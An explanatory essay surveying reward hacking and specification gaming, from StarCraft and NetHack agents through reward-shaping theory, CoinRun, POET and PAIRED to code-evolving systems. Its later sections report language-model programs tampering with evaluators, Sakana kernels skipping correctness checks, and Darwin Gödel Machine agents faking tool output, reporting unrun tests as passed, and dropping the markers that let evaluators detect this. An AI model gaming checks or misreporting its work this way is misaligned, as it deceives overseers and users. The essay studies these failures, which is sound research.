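Their collection, published in August 2026, is a sequel to the one by Lehman and colleagues and covers machine learning as a whole. It contains 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen cases are new, and ten come from interviews, papers and blog posts. In one, a level-building program seems to have colluded with one of the two agents it was supposed to test fairly. Both collections began with a public call for surprises, the newer one especially for unsafe ones, so the newer collection can't show how often such surprises happen.

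OpenAI suggested that learning from human demonstrations, or asking people to judge the agent's play, might have prevented the circling. But agents can also exploit human judgement. Dharna and colleagues include a 2017 experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot hand and chose the ones where it seemed closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object without touching it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The team solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

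### Shields, monsters and flowers

Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each soldier and the agents must learn to fight as a team. They rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy, measured as lost hit points or shield points. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that recharge.

Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents stopped killing Protoss units when they had the chance. Instead, they let the shields recover, shot them down again and repeated the cycle. If an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and the reward counts only damage, killing it earns 150 points once. Stripping its shield earns 50 points each time the shield grows back, so after four rounds the agent has earned more than it would from the kill. If the enemy's shields did not recharge, the same reward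 would have favoured killing it.

The agents still gamed the battles in experiments without the reward for damage. Their rewards rose, and the team assumed that they were learning to fight. Jakob Foerster, another member of the team, recalls that the agents had instead learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over the soldiers and fought rather well. This time the flaw was in the environment's boundary, and the team fixed it by stopping the built-in player from taking over.

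In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Agents almost never manage this, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which also counts killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of descending.

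Another NetHack agent also stayed on the first level. Martin Klissarov and colleagues gave it the task of reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and extra rewards based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. It was scored as succeeding 40% of the time, on a task where earlier methods had often failed. The researchers watched it play and saw it hunt for a monster called the yellow mold, kill it and eat it. In NetHack this causes hallucinations, which randomly change how every monster on the screen looks. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the agent passed because the test checked only for the Oracle's symbol beside the agent.

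Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole. Klissarov's team suspected that the extra rewards made their agent explore more widely and so exposed it to rarer parts of the game.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen, to encourage it to explore. It left the first room quickly but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing slightly new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

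### A bonus that pays on every lap

The rewards for damage in StarCraft and for new screens in Pokémon were both shaping rewards, like the credit Layzell gave for signal strength to circuits that did not yet oscillate. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example of how such a reward can defeat its purpose.

A simulated cyclist starts on the first of four squares in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move between squares loses 1 point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100, so riding straight there earns 100 − 3 = 97. To help the cyclist learn the way, the designer adds 3 points for every move forward between squares, which raises the total for the direct route to 106. But a move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the cyclist gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. After 107 of these laps,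 it has more points than the direct route would earn, and it can still ride to the goal later. If rewards keep their full value over time and nothing ends the ride, finishing is never the best move.

Klassen quotes a 1998 case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

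The designer can fix this by subtracting as many points for a move back as the agent gained for the move forward. The designer gives each state of the world a number, called its potential, and adds any change in potential to the agent's reward. In Klassen's example the four squares have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A move forward still earns 3 extra points, but a move back now loses 3. The agent therefore loses 2 points overall by going forward and back, as it did before the designer added any extra rewards.

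Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the general rule in 1999:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here F is the shaping reward for a move from state s to state s′, and Φ is the potential. The discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F to any reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

We can see why by adding up the shaping rewards for three moves, with each later reward discounted:

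(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel out, so the total shaping reward depends only on where the episode starts, where it ends and how many steps it takes. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s₀). The same is true of an episode that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Every policy that starts in the same state then receives the same total shaping reward, so no detour can increase it.

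*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common misreading that a loop earns no shaping reward at all. Single moves in a loop can earn large rewards. If two squares have potentials of 0 and 10 and γ is 0.9, moving up earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and moving back earns 0 − 10 = −10. The second reward comes one step later, so it is discounted to −9, and the lap adds nothing. Without γ in the shaping formula, moving up would earn 10 and each lap would produce a net gain of 1.

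The theorem also has a converse. A bonus for moves between states is safe in every possible world, whatever the world's rules and original reward, only if it has this form, apart from rescaling the original reward or adding a constant to it. Other bonuses may also be safe in a particular world.

### What the theorem leaves open

According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in finite episodes only if the potential is zero in every state where an episode can end. Otherwise an agent could gain by ending its episode in a high-potential state. But meeting this condition can create an odd incentive during learning, which *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyzes in a grid with lava.

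The potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance, so it rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Falling into lava ends the episode, so lava must also have a potential of 0. An agent halfway to the goal gets at most about 0.12 in shaping reward for a step towards it, but 0.5 for stepping into lava, which raises the potential from −0.5 to 0. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal give the same total shaping reward, so only the task's own reward distinguishes them. Shaping doesn't change the best policy, but an agent that has not yet found the goal might learn to jump into the lava first.

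The theorem also assumes that the original reward is worth preserving. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) describe the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. This explains the circling, but replacing the target points with a potential-based reward would not have been enough, because the game gave no points for finishing. Without the target points, every way of driving would have been equally good, so the designer would also have had to add a reward for finishing.

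Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, combined a bad proxy reward with a safe form of reward shaping. A robot in a five-by-five room was supposed to carry four patches of dirt to a bin, but it earned reward for every square that did not look dirty to a sensor. Covering dirt with a rug therefore earned as much as removing it. For the shaping, Osei added a potential-based reward that led the robot towards the dirt and the bin. After 500 training episodes, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor but had put nothing in the bin.

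A second robot lost 2 points whenever it covered dirt or ended an episode still holding some. It also scored 23, but it delivered two of the four patches. It had trained for longer and learned from examples of proper cleaning, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Osei had to know both tricks in advance to penalise them.

### When one reward can safely replace another

Potential-based shaping is safe because it leaves the ranking of policies as it was. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which other changes to a reward are safe. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

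J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under each function. In other words, the two rewards disagree about which policy is better, so an improvement by one measure can make things worse by the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together, although the owner would get 1 from the attic and 2 from the other rooms. The proxy and the owner's true reward are therefore a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the owner, so the pair is unhackable.

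That second result holds only if the robot can't choose at random whether to clean a room. If it can, one possible policy is to clean the attic half the time and do nothing else, which scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the owner's measure. Another is to always clean the kitchen, which scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the owner's measure. The two measures rank these policies in opposite orders, so a proxy that looked safe is now hackable.

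Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a policy together with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them rates all the policies the same. The set of all policies that choose actions from the current state alone meets this condition. The subset of those policies within a small margin of the best also meets it, so ignoring bad policies does not help. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

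However, if the list of policies is finite and at least two of them lead to different behaviour, every reward has some unhackable partner that is not constant and ranks the policies differently. The robot that never acts at random is an example, because it has a finite list of policies.

By this standard, rearranging the targets would probably not have made the CoastRunners score a safe proxy for winning, because the two would still have ranked some pair of policies differently. The layout did affect whether a policy that failed at racing could earn the top score, and how easily training could reach that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackable rewards often do no harm. Their definition counts even a dishwashing reward as hackable if the robot could have solved climate change instead, since that would be better for the world but score lower, although training a robot to wash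 dishes is unlikely to produce such a policy.

A later definition, which Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues use in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), starts from an existing policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it counts as hackable if the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the existing one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. It also fits CoastRunners well. When people race, hitting targets and getting round the course presumably go together, but the agent that did best on targets finished no races.

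### CoinRun, where the reward was correct

Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is specified correctly. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. A program generates levels with varied hazards and layouts, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

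The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still dodged the hazards skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels, and it got the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50%. The trained agent seems mostly to have picked up coins that lay in its way, and its slightly higher score may come from its skill at staying alive.

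Anyone who watched the CoastRunners boat could see the problem during training. The CoinRun agent made a mistake like that of the gardener that watered at the blue labels, and people could see it only after the coin had moved.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to head for the wall beside the coin or simply to move right. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same levels.

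Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation helped further. Even 2% creates a small difference in average reward. Suppose an agent that always runs right hits half of the displaced coins. It earns 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9 points per level, against 10 for one that seeks the coin. When the coin was always at the end, both agents earned the same, so the reward could not favour either one. The many thousands of varied levels had not helped, because they varied everything except the one feature that separated the two goals. Jakobi had likewise varied the length of a corridor to stop controllers from relying on time.

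An agent can learn to find the coin without seeing it everywhere in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin lay anywhere in the rightmost fifth, and that agent went on to find coins in any part of the level. Training an agent to find cheese in a maze took more variation. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner, it went to that corner wherever they later put the cheese. The agent improved when they let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner during training, but it kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner often had no cheese in it by then.

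An agent can also learn a substitute that matches the reward only imperfectly. In another maze game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

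## Hide-and-seek agents and automatically generated training worlds

To stop an agent from running past the coin or hoarding keys, a designer has to know which feature of the levels to vary. Two approaches may reduce the need to know this in advance. The first makes agents compete, so that each side's improvements create new problems for the other. The second uses a program to build training worlds suited to what the agents can already do. Both have produced skills that nobody specified, though people still chose what the worlds could contain and how to judge them.

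### Six strategies from one reward

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in simulated physics. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly generated walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

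At each step, hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite score. Agents received no reward for touching boxes or ramps. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, hiders began pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them to make a fort. After another 75 million, seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. Within 10 million more, hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building their fort.

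The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after a total of 380 million games, seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and "surf" it to the fort. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it moved the box too. Hiders then learned to lock every box before building, although teams of one or two often ran out of time.

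Hiders also exploited the physics. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders could force a ramp through the wall by pushing it into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, so seekers could no longer use it.

### Why the boxes were worth using

In the first version of the game, the play area had no edge, so hiders could pick up a wall, hold it between themselves and the seekers, and run backwards forever. They always won this way and had no reason to build anything. The team added boundary walls and took 10 points from any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square. The penalty did not depend on whether agents used tools, but it removed the strategy that had made forts unnecessary.

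Baker and colleagues also removed features of the world to see which stages still appeared. They attribute the full sequence to random variation between games, but their results point to walls and team size. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had one agent and the number and shape of the boxes never changed. Without walls, four stages appeared when teams had one to three agents, and only two appeared when each team had one. Walls add variety, but they also provide ready-made sides for a fort, and a larger team can move more boxes, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from these practical advantages.

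Small changes to a secondary goal also altered what the hiders built. In one version, they could eat food while hidden, and each piece reappeared somewhere else in a central square after they ate it. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as those of the play area, hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When the sides were a sixth as long, they learned this with a third as much training. When the sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

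In another version, hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

The team also trained agents with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. These agents moved boxes a good deal when the reward tracked only the boxes' positions, but much less when it also tracked details such as rotation and speed, so someone had to choose by hand which quantities to track. Competition removed the need for that choice, as the hide-and-seek agents used boxes without it in a world where boxes could block a line of sight.

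### Mixed results outside the game

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything more general by training them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with agents trained from scratch and agents first trained to seek unfamiliar states.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They were slightly worse than the novelty-seekers at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. Even though they had practiced building forts, they ended up no better than agents trained from scratch at building a shelter around a cylinder, and took slightly longer to reach that level.

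Agents taken from later stages of hide-and-seek did better on the memory and navigation tasks. On the building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as the rest. Baker and colleagues think the skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse easily. They also believe this world would probably not produce a seventh stage, so competition led to new strategies only while the boxes, ramps and physics allowed them.

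### POET and its rule for keeping a course

A generator can change the training world. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) evolved obstacle courses alongside the two-legged walkers that had to cross them. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker. It then repeatedly creates new courses by mutating old ones, trains each walker on its own course, and tests whether a walker from one course would do better on another course than that course's current walker.

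A course can produce offspring only once its walker scores at least 200. The program tries that walker on each new course and discards courses where it scores below 50, which suggests they are too hard, or above 300, which suggests they are too easy. The program gives priority to the most novel of the remaining courses. When the population is full, it removes the oldest course.

POET never solved a course in the hardest category unless it could move walkers between courses. One walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept tripping, but eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349. Further training of the crouching walker reached only 309.

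Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on some of the hard courses POET had solved. Solving a course required a score of 230, but the best scores on three of these courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to stand still in front of an obstacle. Training on a series of steadily harder courses worked for many of the easier target courses but not for the hardest.

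These comparisons favour POET, because every target was a course it had already solved. They show that its indirect route mattered for solving those courses, but not that it could solve a course chosen in advance.

The designers no longer drew each course, but they still wrote the code that described it. The code had settings for stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and roughness, each with a maximum. The upper limit on gap width, for example, started at 0.8 and could grow by 0.4 per mutation, reaching its maximum of 10 after 23 increases. The walker's body and the reward for moving forward never changed.

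In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) found that the original POET stopped producing new solvable challenges after about 20,000 rounds because it had run out of kinds of obstacle. They replaced its list of terrain settings with a small evolving neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. This network can in principle produce any landscape.

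They also changed the program to measure a course's novelty by how the walkers rank on it, rather than by its settings. A walker that holds one leg up wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but may come first where there are tall stumps. A course that produces an unusual ranking therefore counts as novel, even if nobody has a name for its obstacles.

The improved system was still producing new challenges after 60,000 rounds, though more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues expect it to run out of them eventually, because this body can physically cross only a limited range of landscapes.

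### PAIRED and a generator that took sides

POET's designers set its limits for "too easy" and "too hard" by hand. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues tried to avoid this by training the generator too (*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, 2020). In their method, the designer leaves some features of the world open, such as the positions of the blocks in a maze, and the generator learns to fill them in.

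A generator rewarded whenever an agent fails will build mazes with no way out. PAIRED therefore uses two agents, a protagonist, which the researchers want to train, and an antagonist, which is on the generator's side. It rewards the generator according to an estimate of regret. True regret is the gap between the best possible score and the score the agent got. The best possible score is usually unknown, so PAIRED uses the antagonist's score instead:

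estimated regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

Each maze is scored by subtracting the protagonist's result from the antagonist's. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this score, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. The generator gains only from mazes that the antagonist solves better than the protagonist, because an impossible maze gives 0 − 0 = 0 and a maze that both agents solve equally well also gives 0.

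If faster solutions score higher, the generator is also rewarded for starting with simple mazes. Suppose the antagonist scores 0.9 on a short maze and 0.5 on a long one, while the protagonist fails both. The generator then gets a larger reward for the short maze. Once the protagonist can solve it, the generator has to produce a harder one.

Agents trained with PAIRED solved two difficult hand-designed mazes in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against a purely adversarial generator solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on random block layouts solved neither. Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and antagonist have jointly found their best response, the protagonist has minimised its worst-case regret. They acknowledge that training several agents together may never reach an equilibrium.

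The estimate can miss real regret. If the best possible score on a level is 100 and both agents score 10, true regret is 90, but the estimate is 0, so the generator gets no reward for offering that level again. The estimate can also show regret that has nothing to do with skill, which seems to have happened when the team tried PAIRED on a simulated robot.

In the mazes, the generator placed all the blocks before either agent started, so both faced the same level. On the robot, it could change a joint's resistance during the trial. Dharna and colleagues report that the generator appeared to distinguish between the two agents, making movement harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist. If both agents would score 50 under equal conditions, this might raise the antagonist's score to 80 and lower the protagonist's to 20, giving an estimated regret of 60 even though the agents are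 equally skilful.

The researchers did not fully establish how this happened. Once the agents moved differently, the generator may have been able to distinguish them by the robot's current state. The antagonist may even have learned to return to states that identified it. However, Dennis and colleagues published a successful experiment with a one-legged hopping robot, in which the generator also applied forces at every step. Neither account explains how the failed runs differed from that one.

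PAIRED replaced POET's fixed limits with an assumption that both agents would face the same conditions. The designer could enforce this by making the generator finalize the complete level before the agents start, but that would rule out worlds that change in response to an agent's actions.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

A level of the right difficulty can still teach very little. For example, an agent might spend its whole training learning to arrange the same cutlery in slightly different ways. Researchers have tried to measure novelty with formulas, but agents can exploit these, as the Pokémon agent did when it stayed to watch animated flowers. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) instead asked a language model which tasks people would find interesting, reasoning that it had learned from a vast amount of human writing.

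OMNI first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, which suggests that the agent has more to learn or is forgetting. The language model then uses a list of what the agent can already do to assess the remaining tasks. If it labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies that task's chance of selection by 0.001, then rescales all the chances to add up to 1.

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers chose 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood, and added 90 boring ones that mostly repeated them, such as collecting five pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The table gives the median number of tasks learned across ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

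| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | All tasks learned, of 105 possible |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By changing success rate | 9 | 55 |
| By changing success rate and interest (OMNI) | 14 | 82 |

The filter helped even when the count included the tasks it was meant to avoid, presumably because an agent that is good at collecting one piece of wood can usually collect five. But Zhang and colleagues had decided which tasks were interesting, removed the survival tasks from the game, and shown the language model examples of good choices. The model did almost as well as a filter built from their own labels, which shows that it could reproduce their judgement, but not that it could identify which tasks would lead to the most capable agent in the long run.

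In a later experiment in a simulated kitchen, a language model proposed the tasks itself and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended this use of generated code to the whole environment. One model call proposes a task in words, and another writes a program containing the world, the reward and the rule for ending a trial. A second check of whether the task is interesting compares it with similar ones in an archive. If the task passes, an agent trains on it, and a separate success detector judges whether the agent succeeded. The archive keeps both solved and failed tasks as material for new proposals.

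Because the language model writes general-purpose code, this approach could in principle produce any world a computer can simulate. Faldor and colleagues built a much narrower version, which worked in one existing physics simulator, started from a few task descriptions written by people, and trained a small robot with six possible actions.

The language model also chooses the proxy objectives. For a bridge with moving sections, the reward might be progress across the bridge. People still write the prompt that asks for the reward, and the model learned what counts as an interesting task from human writing. A useful task that people find dull or rarely write about could be filtered out before any agent tries it.

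### Simulators learned from recordings

In all these systems, people programmed the rules of physics. A world model replaces those rules with a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what happens next. An agent can then train on the predictions, which often takes fewer resources than running the real environment.

Dharna and colleagues recount an early warning from 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to avoid monsters' fireballs inside a learned copy of the video game Doom. In some trials the agent found two tricks that were impossible in the real game: it could move in a way that stopped the monsters from ever firing, and when a fireball did begin to form, it could move so as to make the fireball disappear.

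The agent had reached situations unlike those in the recordings, where the network's predictions were wrong. It could also read the network's internal state, which gave it more information than a player would have and made these errors easier to find. Sims could remove a similar exploit by correcting the physics code, but a learned simulator has no single faulty line to correct. Its rules depend on the recordings and on what the network predicts in situations they barely cover.

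Robotics researchers now use these simulators regularly. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes several systems that improve a robot's behaviour through imagined trials, which greatly reduces the need for real ones. Other systems use the same kind of model to compare possible actions before the robot acts. If the same model is used to train and evaluate an agent, an error in the model could let the agent succeed in both training and evaluation.

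*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) proposes a test that would expose this. Researchers fit a world model and a reward model to recordings from an ordinary simulator, train an agent using only those learned models, and then test it in the original simulator. An agent that relied on vanishing fireballs would fail there. But the test needs a trustworthy simulator for comparison, and the benchmark assesses transfer to physical robots separately.

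Language models can also imitate a computer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduced a model that simulates seven kinds of setting in which software agents work, from command-line terminals to graphical interfaces. *False Prophets* (2026) explains that when an agent issues a command, this kind of world model predicts the terminal's reply from the command and the earlier exchange. No computer runs the command, so the reply is less reliable than a virtual machine's, but one model can simulate many different settings.

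*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) lists the choice of training data among the main unsolved problems. If most of the commands in that data worked, a simulated terminal trained on it may report success for a faulty command that a real computer would reject. An agent trained in that terminal would then earn its reward without learning to write the command correctly.

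## Programs evolved by language models

Some systems avoid the errors of a simulated terminal by running every program they produce. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the parents of the next round. The language model's weights stay fixed, unlike those of models trained on coding tasks, so only the programs evolve.

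FunSearch, an early example from Google DeepMind, worked on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. It evolved a short Python function rather than the set itself. The function gave every point a priority, and a fixed program used the priorities to build a set. The evaluator checked whether the set was valid, and the language model wrote new variants of the better functions. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers noticed a symmetry in the code of some high-scoring functions and restricted the search to symmetric sets. This led to the largest improvement in the cap set lower bound in 20 years.

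FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve hundreds of lines of code at a time. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used it to evolve programs that search for an answer. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and is scored on the best answer it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore produce a program that quickly tests millions of candidates.

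### Mutations that make sense as code

Mutations in Tierra and Avida were random, so most of them did nothing useful. A language model reads the parent program, and often its results and some human advice, before suggesting a change. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve, explains in *math discovery at scale* (2025) that many of the model's mistakes score badly and die out, while a few add enough variety to help the search escape a dead end. Georgiev and colleagues found that a strong model sometimes did worse alone than with occasional help from a cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model's ideas were more varied.

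The information given to the model can matter as much as the score. In one geometry problem, where smaller sets were better, AlphaEvolve got stuck on sets that were too large. The team reran the experiment, changing only the prompt to mention that sets of a certain smaller size existed. AlphaEvolve improved at once and eventually reached that size. In Price's equation, mutation guided by such information can make the transmission term positive, so that offspring are better than their parents on average even before selection acts.

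Language models learn about tests along with code, and the programs they write can interfere with the tests used to score them. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that asking a language model for code and then running it seems particularly prone to reward hacking. Some programs altered their own inputs. Others returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, or lists of identical values that triggered a special case. One program located the correct answer in the computer's memory and replaced it with one that was easier to match. Sims's creatures could exploit a bug in the physics, but they could not rewrite their score because their genotype had no instruction for doing so.

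Dharna and colleagues argue that large pretrained models "supercharge" the old failures. Novikov's list makes this plausible, but a direct test would run random mutation and a language model against the same flawed evaluator and count how often each found the flaw.

### Speedups that came from skipping the check

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's graphics chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates code from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into kernels. The system then combines and modifies the kernels to make them faster, and archives successful ones for reuse. Sakana claimed that the results ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code.

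People outside Sakana tested the kernels and could not confirm the claimed speedups. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Within days Sakana published a correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), saying that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers. The company also admitted that the system might still be cheating. The newsletter Import AI (2025) still described some of the results as impressive.

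Once a candidate exploits such a flaw, a search for speed will strongly favour it. Suppose the original code takes 10 milliseconds and the fastest correct kernel takes 5. A kernel that skips almost all of the calculation might finish in 0.1 milliseconds, a hundredfold speedup over the original. That kernel scores zero if the correctness check works, but otherwise it outscores every correct kernel, and later kernels can inherit the exploit through the archive. The largest speedups were therefore the ones that most needed a second test, on an evaluator not used in the search.

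### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves the agent that does the programming, whereas the AI CUDA Engineer evolved kernels for other programs to use. It is named after the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, test each change on coding problems instead.

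Each agent consists of a language model with fixed weights and Python code that gives the model its tools and working methods. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system adds the offspring to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

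After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents could view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. As in Avida, performance sometimes fell along the way to the best result. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. Versions of the system that lacked the archive, or always used the original agent to make the changes, did worse.

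Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents had adapted to only one benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%. When a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran the SWE-bench agent's code, that model's score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. These results give good reason to think that most of the improvement on SWE-bench was real.

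Zhang and colleagues got a different kind of result when they scored agents on whether they faked tool use. When its input was very long, the language model inside the agents sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented reply without running anything. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the evaluator counted this as faked tool use.

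Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 on each. It earned the first point if the evaluator found no imitation, and the second if the model also used tools every time the agent called it. One agent reached an average of 1.67 by honest means, after its ancestors had acquired better records of tool use and ways to remove false reports. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Although the instructions had told this agent not to change the markers the evaluator looked for, its code no longer wrote them, and the false reports continued undetected.

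The researchers had hidden the evaluator's checking functions from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see those functions. But the agent's own code produced the markers used to record tool use, so selection could change this part of the evaluation just as it could change an editing tool. Recording tool use in a separate program that the agent could not edit would have prevented this particular form of cheating.

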